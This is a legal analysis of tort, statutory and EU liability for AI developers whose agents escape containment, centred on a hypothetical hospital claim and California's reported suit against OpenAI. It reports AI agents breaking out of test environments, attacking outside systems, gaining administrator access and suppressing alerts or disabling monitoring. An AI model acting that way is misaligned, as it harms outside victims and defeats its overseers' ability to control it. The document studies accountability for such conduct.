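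The first and third require physical injury, and nobody was hurt. The second depends on catastrophic risk, which means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is the closest fit because it requires no injury. But a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone at the company, and the statute also excludes deception during a test that the developer designed to elicit it.

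For the same reasons, Developer D would not have to report the attack on the hospital unless its agent had deceived it. If a patient died because of the damage, D would probably have to report a loss of control that caused a death.

A developer's duty to follow its framework is separate from its duty to report incidents, and a developer can breach the first without causing any harm. If a developer had promised in its statutory framework to contain models during testing, it could violate SB 53 by breaking that promise even if nothing reportable happened. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside both the enforcement and disclosure rules. This may be right for OpenAI, but whether the enforcement rules apply to other developers in similar cases will depend on what they promised.

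In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, it requested amendments that would:

- extend the law to models still in training or evaluation;
- require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents;
- strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

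OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as model conduct capable of both bypassing an outsider's security controls and compromising that outsider's confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits this definition well. The definition would probably cover D's hospital too, since an agent that can damage patient records can presumably read them.

The monitoring requirement would be a larger change than the reporting one. SB 53 now requires D to monitor its agents only because D promised to. If the legislature required monitoring directly, D could no longer remove the duty by editing its framework, and the hospital could cite a statute that required the precaution D neglected.

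### Could the hospital rely on a violation?

Under the US doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish that the defendant fell below the standard of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision with a car while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required. New York's highest court held that driving without them was negligence if he had no excuse, so the jury could not decide that he had been careful enough. The hospital would like the same result for the missing meetings, because then it wouldn't need an expert to explain what a reasonable developer does.

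California treats the doctrine as a presumption. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, a court presumes the defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused death or injury to a person or property, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of occurrence, and the claimant belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. D would have difficulty showing this because its committee never met.

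D has a good argument that SB 53 was not meant to prevent this kind of occurrence. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that a statute required, and the sea washed them overboard. Their owner could not rely on the statute because its purpose was to prevent disease, not drowning. D would argue that SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and that $40 million is only 4% of its threshold for property damage.

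The hospital could answer that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk names a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight." Unlike the sheep, the hospital suffered the kind of harm the law addressed, only on a smaller scale. The answer is reasonable, but a court could easily reply that scale is what makes a risk catastrophic.

The bigger obstacle is probably that D wrote the standard itself. Courts defer to safety statutes because a legislature has already decided what care requires. The lawmakers behind the buggy rule chose to require lights, but California's lawmakers did not choose D's committee or the size of its team. If a violation automatically proved negligence, D's legal duty to strangers would depend on how much it had promised, and a developer that had promised nothing about monitoring could not be negligent per se for neglecting it. A judge may well think this gives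 companies too much control over the standard of care.

The lawmakers' stated purpose also helps D. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature said it intended to create more transparency, so D could argue that the statute aims to inform the public and the government, not to protect particular hospitals. But in the same sentence, the legislature added that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, so it seems to have expected negligence law to keep applying.

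WSGR Data Advisor notes that New York and Illinois expressly disclaim any private right to sue over violations. California has no such disclaimer, though only its attorney general can seek the penalties, so the hospital is somewhat better placed there. Even in New York and Illinois, the hospital would be suing for ordinary negligence and offering the violation as proof of carelessness, not suing over the violation itself.

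It is debatable whether the disclaimers also prevent that use. All three statutes provide that their duties add to those under other laws and that they do not limit existing rights or remedies. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for "any alleged harm, injury or damage". A developer would have little need for that right if victims could never sue it. In Illinois, negligence per se would be hard to establish anyway, because courts there normally treat the violation of a safety statute as strong but rebuttable evidence of negligence.

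By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate Senate bill introduced in February, would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. D's missing analysts look like negligence, so for harms covered by that bill, publication could protect D from liability to its victims.

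The hospital will probably do best to use the violation as ordinary evidence. The statute still helps, because a company's rules are no longer entirely private when a statute requires the company to follow them, and this weakens the Virginia courts' reason for excluding private rules.

People who lost money or property because of a statutory violation can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats the violation of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. They can obtain an injunction or get back money that the defendant took from them, but they can't recover the $40 million because the law doesn't provide for damages.

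### Protective laws in Germany

Suppose the hospital is in Hamburg. § 823(2) of the German Civil Code covers culpable violations of laws that protect others. Unlike § 823(1), it can cover purely financial loss, so if D broke such a law, the hospital might not have to prove that corrupted data counts as damage to property.

Like D's framework, the EU code of practice is not a law, even for a developer that has signed it. The hospital would have to rely on Article 55 of the AI Act and show that the article protects individuals as well as the general public. Protecting individuals does not have to be the article's main purpose.

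The Act defines systemic risk by a model's large-scale effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", so a German court could conclude that Article 55 protects society and that individual victims must rely on other laws. The hospital would point to the Act's general aim of ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and argue that nobody can protect public health without protecting patients. It would still have to explain why damage to its records falls within that aim.

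The diesel-emissions litigation offers some support for the hospital's claim. Germany's highest civil court at first held that the EU's rules on approving vehicles did not protect a buyer's financial interest in avoiding an unwanted purchase. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that those rules do protect individual buyers, and in June the German court changed its position. Buyers could then recover 5% to 15% of the purchase price under § 823(2) for a negligent violation, whereas the claimant in the Audi case had to prove deliberate wrongdoing. But each of these buyers had received a certificate stating that their car complied with the rules, and the hospital has received nothing comparable from D.

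In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a breach of a protective duty caused an AI system's harmful output. The hospital therefore has to prove this causal link under ordinary German law.

A Hamburg court could still consider SB 53. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a German court would normally apply German law to damage that occurs in Germany. But when it judges D's conduct, it must also consider, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, the safety rules in force where D acted. If D runs its agents from California, the hospital could argue that SB 53 already required D to hold the meetings it had promised.

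## California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack on November 16, 2026, but he appears to have relied on two older and broader laws. One forbids unfair business practices, and the other lets public officials stop a public nuisance. Neither requires him to show that any OpenAI employee was careless, and he mostly doesn't try. *People v. OpenAI* is largely about how the company organized its testing, so it raises many of the same issues as the hospital's claim against Developer D.

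### The facts alleged

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's complaint refers to hundreds of agents working together, and *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) puts the number at 700. No human had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

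Bonta describes several similar attacks that OpenAI and outsiders have identified since then. The targets included informational websites, databases of widely used software code, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.

OpenAI reportedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control more than 80 times, but these incidents are hard to interpret without details, which Bonta accuses the company of withholding. If many happened before July, a court might reason as the *Bundesgerichtshof* did about the forwarding company's dangerous shipments and conclude that management should have noticed the pattern. If most happened later, they are poor evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July, though they may show that the danger continues.

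Bonta has yet to prove any of these allegations. He makes them all on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they believe but cannot yet vouch for personally.

### How Bonta pleads a faulty organization

Bonta attributes the attack to an "internal culture" at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation, but no executive or engineer. He also listed 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants he may identify later. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that anyone could pass the blame to machines at his press conference. He treats the agents as something OpenAI operated badly, and so avoids the difficulty they create under Germany's § 831.

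His main allegations are of four types:

| Type | What Bonta alleges | What he would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with weak monitoring, and left out safeguards that its released models have | How the testing worked, and that a safer arrangement was reasonable |
| Own rules | OpenAI did not comply with its internal policies | Which policy applied, and what staff did instead |
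| Knowledge | OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models were unpredictable, and ignored or missed signs of escapes | What information OpenAI had, who received it and when |
| Misleading statements | OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight | What OpenAI told the public, and what was true at the time |

The allegation about culture probably matters least in law. Unlike Australia's Criminal Code, the two laws that Bonta cites have no test of corporate culture, so he could win without proving anything about it. The allegation mainly helps him explain why several failures occurred together and why they might recur.

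Bonta's evidence about monitoring is more specific. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim. But one undetected attack does not show what better monitoring would have involved, and OpenAI may argue that its arrangements were normal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Bonta could answer, as Hand did about the tugs, that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions.

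Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments. There can be a good reason for this, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. A court would have to consider the whole arrangement, because weaker safeguards in the model might be reasonable if the test environment was secure and somebody was watching it.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If an employee saw the signs and ignored them, that person was probably careless, and in a negligence suit OpenAI would be vicariously liable. If the signs were missed because they were in logs that nobody was assigned to read, the failure may be purely organizational. Bonta doesn't have to choose between these yet, and he probably can't, because OpenAI has the records he would need.

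The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies matters most for safety frameworks but is also the vaguest. Bonta does not identify a policy in his opening paragraphs. If he means a policy OpenAI published, such as its Preparedness Framework, a breach would also support his allegation that the company misled the public. A private security manual could not have misled anyone outside the company, but, as in *Dillenbeck*, it would still show which precautions the company considered practical.

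Another possible source of rules is the agreement that Bonta signed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement is binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If that committee never reviewed the models that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI may have broken a promise it made directly to the state. Such a promise should be easier to enforce than one in a framework, which is not made to any specific party. However, Bonta sued for unfair competition and nuisance, not for breach of the agreement.

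### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's title cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, the same two legal bases that Katz (2026) gives in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53 or any safety framework by name. So Bonta does not seem to have sued under SB 53 itself, although he could still cite a violation of it in his unfair-competition claim.

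Bonta had reasons to prefer the broader laws. SB 53's rule on misleading statements excuses a developer that spoke reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, and it expressly allows injunctions. He also does not have to fit the Hugging Face attack into any of SB 53's narrow definitions. But the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

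His suit is therefore unlikely to resolve the Midas Project's complaints, which depend on what SB 53 requires of a developer whose framework is unclear.

### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta has to prove only one of these.

An *unlawful* practice is one that violates some other law. For example, the plaintiffs in an earlier suit alleged that ChatGPT in effect practiced psychotherapy without a license (summarized in McGuireWoods, 2025). Bonta could cite SB 53 as the other law. He could also cite nuisance law, but then his two claims would largely overlap.

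A practice is *fraudulent* for this purpose if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. Reliance was the weak point in the hospital's negligent undertaking claim.

The best precedent for applying this rule to safety promises is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s, Nike responded to reports of abuse in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending the working conditions there. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment protects. The California Supreme Court held in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the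 statements were true. OpenAI's descriptions of how it tests its models seem similar, at least those addressed to customers.

OpenAI could argue that terms like "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false, and courts do tolerate general boasts. They are less tolerant of claims that someone can check, so telling the public that a committee reviews every escape is riskier than saying that the company takes safety seriously.

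Promises are harder to classify. If a developer promises in January to monitor all its agents and stops in June, it has broken the promise. But the promise was misleading in January only if the developer did not mean to keep it or had no realistic way to do so. If the developer leaves the promise on its website after June, readers will reasonably take it to describe what the company does now, which is false.

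An *unfair* practice comes closest to organizational fault. California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, much as courts do under Hand's formula for negligence. Under this test, a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's way of testing was worth the danger to other people's computers. Other courts ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy the legislature has declared. Under that test, the legislature's findings about due care in SB 53 might help Bonta even if OpenAI did not violate the statute.

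A judge would decide all this without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to one when the state seeks penalties and an injunction under this law. As in Germany, there would be no risk of jurors mistaking OpenAI's internal rules for legal requirements.

The size of the penalty would depend mainly on how the judge counts violations. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty for 80 of them would be at most $200,000. Penalties for misleading statements can be much larger, because courts may count each time a company distributed them. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta therefore has a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told the public, even if its testing arrangements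 were the more serious failure.

An attorney general could bring the same kind of claim against D and would have less trouble than the hospital. If D left its framework on its website while the committee never met, the attorney general could argue that the text was misleading without asking an expert how many analysts a reasonable developer employs. But this claim depends on D having made the promise. If D had published nothing, the attorney general would have to show that running agents with such a small team was itself unfair or a nuisance.

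### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property that affects a considerable number of people at once. Traditional examples include a polluting factory and a blocked highway. The Civil Code section that Bonta cites lets authorized officials abate, or end, a public nuisance.

Bonta's hardest task may be to show that OpenAI's conduct affected enough people, since the July attack hit one company directly. He argues that the testing itself endangers anything connected to the internet. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that Bonta fears interference with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they want more than a theoretical possibility of harm. The other incidents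 are therefore very important to the claim, which gives Bonta another reason to press OpenAI for details about them.

California courts have sometimes applied nuisance law well beyond factories and highways. In 2017, an appeals court held three lead paint manufacturers liable for promoting their product for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's allegations about what OpenAI knew would support a similar argument. In January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*, an appeals court declined to review a ruling that let a nuisance claim over a lawful, commonly used product go past the pleading stage. The Chamber, a business group, had urged the court to reject liability for merely making and selling such a product.

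That objection applies less to Bonta's claim, because it concerns what OpenAI's own agents did during its own tests, not something it sold. In this respect OpenAI is more like the polluting factory than the paint manufacturers. In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. People living near a factory might make a similar argument.

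### What a judge could order

Bonta wants an order that changes how OpenAI operates. An injunction has to tell the defendant what it must do, so a judge cannot just order a company to be safe. In August, Lecher reported, OpenAI announced changes that could serve as terms: more isolated test environments, limits on internet access, tighter control over model weights and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning. Bonta generally cannot use these later improvements to prove fault, but a judge could consider them when deciding what to order.

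If OpenAI then violated the order, it could be in contempt of court and owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The order would require OpenAI to follow a practice it had adopted voluntarily, even if it later revised its framework.

OpenAI may reply that it has fixed the problem and that a judge has nothing left to order. Bonta seems to have anticipated this. Boone reported that Bonta points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

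Barmann reported that the suit seeks monetary damages, but its title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". The last category covers the profits that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up. Private claimants generally cannot recover such profits under the Unfair Competition Law, but a separate statute lets the attorney general recover them. A finding against OpenAI after a trial might help Hugging Face if it sued for its own losses, because California courts sometimes stop a defendant from reopening an issue it has already lost.

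### OpenAI's response

OpenAI objected that Bonta had singled it out over an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on its agents' misbehavior, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

OpenAI's objection that it was singled out is a weak legal defense, since an attorney general can choose whom to sue. It is more useful as evidence that no developer yet knows how to prevent such incidents. That would make it harder to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable, but easier to argue that OpenAI misled the public, because no developer should assure people that it tests these agents under strict control if nobody can reliably contain them.

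Bonta repeated in a November 22 newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The phrase recalls Delaware's oversight cases, but Bonta has not sued any directors. A defendant in California has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before mid-December. Its lawyers will probably begin by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, would not violate either law.

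If the judge rejects that argument, the ruling will establish only that these laws can apply to how a developer tests its models. A victory for Bonta at trial would mean more, but how much would depend on the ground. If he won because OpenAI's statements were misleading, other developers would learn that the state can punish them for describing safeguards they do not have, but they would learn little about how to monitor their agents. If he won on unfairness or nuisance, the judge would have to explain why OpenAI's arrangements were unreasonable, and D's hospital could cite that explanation. Even then, the decision would not bind other California courts. Only a published opinion from an appeals court would do that, and there would be no such opinion if the case settled.

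### Two suits with different targets

On November 12, four days before Bonta filed suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want a court order barring further development of the most advanced models. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.

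The nonprofits' claim is nearly the opposite of a claim for organizational fault. Bonta's case assumes that OpenAI could have tested its models safely if it had organized the work better. If the nonprofits are right, D would still have been dangerous with a full monitoring team and a committee that met every week. D's framework would matter mainly as an admission that the danger existed. The nonprofits already use executives' warnings this way. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

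The nonprofits could lose before a judge considers any of this. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may be enough here. Courts can also decline to use the law to settle complex questions of economic policy, such as whether to halt AI development. A defeat on either ground would not affect Bonta's case. A victory would establish that developing these models is unfair in itself, so whether a developer had followed its framework would matter little.

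Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT as a consumer product. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children, while OpenAI marketed it as safe. His ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and he wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October.

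In Florida's case, Uthmeier alleges some organizational failures, including that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). He also uses one of OpenAI's published documents to show who was responsible for what. To justify suing the OpenAI Foundation in Florida, he alleges that it sets the organization's safety mission and publishes the "Model Specifications", which contain policies for developing and deploying ChatGPT. A claimant in another case could use a safety framework in the same way, to identify which part of the organization was supposed to act.

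In September Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. If the judge grants the motion, OpenAI will have to accept outside oversight before anyone has proved that its own oversight was inadequate.

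The negligence count could be the most useful to other claimants, because the court would have to decide what reasonable care requires of a developer. But like Lines, Uthmeier blames Altman personally for much of what went wrong, and he alleges that Altman chose which features ChatGPT would have. A jury that agreed could find against OpenAI without considering whether it had enough safety staff or whether their warnings reached anyone who could act on them.

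## Causation, proof and the limits of damages

California's attorney general can win penalties from OpenAI without proving that better monitoring would have stopped its agents. The hospital may have excellent evidence that Developer D was careless, but to recover damages it must also prove that this carelessness caused its $40 million loss.

Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a claimant has to trace the injury to the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct, not just to the conduct as a whole. D's agent plainly damaged the records, but it is much less clear that the size of the monitoring team contributed to the damage.

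### What a full team would have changed

Suppose an expert testifies that there was an 80% chance of an alert before the agent reached the records, and a 50% chance that a full team would have read the alert and stopped the agent in time. Proper monitoring would then have had a 40% chance of preventing the damage (0.8 × 0.5). In an ordinary US civil case, the hospital must show that prevention was more likely than not, so it recovers nothing. If the expert had put the team's chance of stopping the agent at 65%, the combined chance would be 52% and the hospital would recover all $40 million.

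The idle committee is even harder to connect to the damage. Failures near the top of an organization can be the hardest to link to an accident, even when they are the easiest to prove. The committee would have had to meet, hear about the backlog, ask for more analysts and get them hired in time. If each step was 80% likely, the chance of all four was about 41%. Multiplying that by the 40% chance that a full team would have stopped the agent gives about a 16% chance that the agent would have been stopped if the committee had met.

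The all-or-nothing rule also lets a careless developer off too lightly when its carelessness usually makes no difference to the outcome. If D's agents damaged ten hospitals in the same circumstances, a full team would have prevented the damage at four of them on average, saving $160 million, yet D would pay nothing. Under proportional recovery, each hospital would receive 40% of its loss, or $16 million, and D would pay the $160 million that its carelessness cost.

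Courts that allow proportional recovery do so mainly in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts let the family of a man whose doctor had missed his stomach cancer recover for the 37.5% chance of survival he had lost, but it limited its decision to medical malpractice. The House of Lords rejected proportional recovery in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. German judges generally have to be convinced of a fact before they can rely on it, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", so showing that a fact is 52% likely would probably not be enough.

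### When the defendant's failure leaves no evidence

The hospital may struggle to find an expert who can defend any percentage, partly because nobody at D was watching the agent. Courts have sometimes held this kind of gap in the evidence against the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

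D's missing analysts would also have been witnesses, which is an argument for shifting the burden of proof to D. But the shift helps the hospital only if the evidence is absent or evenly balanced. If the jury accepts the 40% figure, D has shown a 60% chance that a full team would also have failed, and D wins.

US courts have other ways to help claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. D's safety framework could help the hospital use this reasoning. If the framework explains that D monitors its agents to keep them out of other people's computers, the hospital can show that it suffered the kind of accident that makes poor monitoring negligent. A framework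 that promises monitoring without giving a reason would help less.

Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, and that judges tend to demand less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have found him alive, but the appeals court still held the defendant liable for full damages. So the idle committee may help the hospital by making D's neglect look worse, even though its causal connection to the harm is weak.

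The *Bundesgerichtshof* took a similar approach in 2017, in the case of a girl who became entangled in a buoy rope at a swimming lake and suffered brain damage. It held that anyone who grossly neglects a professional or organizational duty to protect life and health must prove that proper care would not have prevented the injury. To rely on this rule, the hospital would have to show that D's neglect was gross and that monitoring the agents was meant to protect people's health, not just their data. D would then have to convince the judge that a full team would have made no difference, and a 60% chance of that would not be enough.

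### Inferring carelessness from the break-in

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and the court let the jury infer negligence because barrels don't usually fall on people when their handlers take care. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for AI. A model could count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A claimant who proved this could reach the jury with no other evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had not been negligent.

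D's agent would qualify under the first test, since a person who broke into a hospital's computers would commit a crime. The hospital would no longer need an expert on how many analysts a reasonable developer employs, which would help because few experts are independent of the developers. The doctrine might also make causation easier to prove. If agents rarely break out when developers are careful, then D's carelessness, whatever form it took, probably caused the breakout.

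But breakouts may not be rare even when developers are careful. If OpenAI is right that every major developer has this problem, a break-in is weak evidence that D was careless. The best reply is probably that running an agent nobody can contain may itself be negligent.

Another concern is that claimants who can win by proving a malfunction have less reason to investigate how a developer makes decisions. Such investigations often inform regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously but thinks it unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Claimants would still have a financial reason to look for serious wrongdoing, because proving it can increase their damages.

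Under this doctrine, the framework would become more important to D than to the hospital. The break-in alone would get the hospital's claim to a jury. D would then want to show that it had designed a sound system and followed it, much as an employer must under § 831.

### What the EU lost in 2025

In an American court, a claimant whose suit survives a motion to dismiss can demand the other side's documents and question its employees under oath, so the hospital would probably see D's staffing tables and alert logs. German courts can order a party to produce documents, but the claimant usually has to identify them fairly precisely.

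The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before a suit, if the claim was plausible and the company had refused to hand the evidence over. If a defendant in a suit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

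Second, the court would have presumed that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's output if:

- the fault breached a legal duty directly intended to protect against that damage;
- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output;
- the claimant proved that the output caused the damage.

The European Commission gave the example of a company that breaches a duty to keep an AI system within certain limits and whose system causes damage outside them. This closely resembles D's case. Failing to file documents would not have triggered the presumption. D might have compared its committee's failure to meet to missing paperwork, but it could hardly have made the same comparison for the missing analysts. Breaching the framework would not have been enough either, because the duty had to come from EU or national law.

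This presumption might have let a hospital in Hamburg recover the full $40 million, since D could not easily have rebutted it by showing a 60% chance that better monitoring would have failed. But the hospital would first have had to prove D's fault, and the disclosure rule would not have helped it do so, because D's research agent is probably not high-risk. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would also have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

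The Commission foresaw no agreement on the proposed AI Liability Directive, so it announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025 and made it official that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that Parliament's internal-market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

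The attacks by AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules in October, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

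### What the new Product Liability Directive offers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies first sell or use in the EU from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Some member states will miss that deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that, as of December 4, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill.

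The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage resulted from an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary circumstances. It presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

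The malfunction rule is close to what Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt. US product liability requires a sale or some other distribution, but the directive also covers products that a company makes for its own use, provided the company uses them in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The directive would apparently not cover an agent that D runs only in California.

The hospital could not claim under the directive in any case, because only natural persons can, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because the hospital's records no longer showed an allergy might have a claim if D ran the agent in the EU. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company that sells an agent is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

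In such a claim, D's structure would hardly matter, because an agent that breaks into strangers' computers is probably defective whether two analysts or twenty are watching it. The framework would mainly affect D's defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. D would struggle to argue this if it had published a warning about agents breaking into other people's computers.

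### Financial losses and other people's attacks

D has argued from the start that corrupted data is a purely financial loss. Common-law courts rarely compensate such losses in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court denied recovery for negligence to a lender that had lost money by relying on a careless audit, because the accountants had not been working for the lender.

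The hospital's claim would be even weaker if the agent had only read its records. Ramakrishnan describes a model that keeps entering someone's database without damaging it, causing the owner to spend heavily to understand the threat. A human who did this might violate the federal hacking statute, but the owner has no remedy in tort.

To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts require developers to take care not to create agents that act in ways that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. One argument for this duty is that developers promised governments they would guard against such behavior, so a court could refuse to let them deny the responsibility. Ramakrishnan concedes that this stretches the usual rule, because the victims did not rely on the promises.

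In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the investment bank that employed him for failing to supervise him, although their loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from his earlier behavior that he might commit fraud. By analogy, records of earlier escapes by D's agents could support a duty to supervise them.

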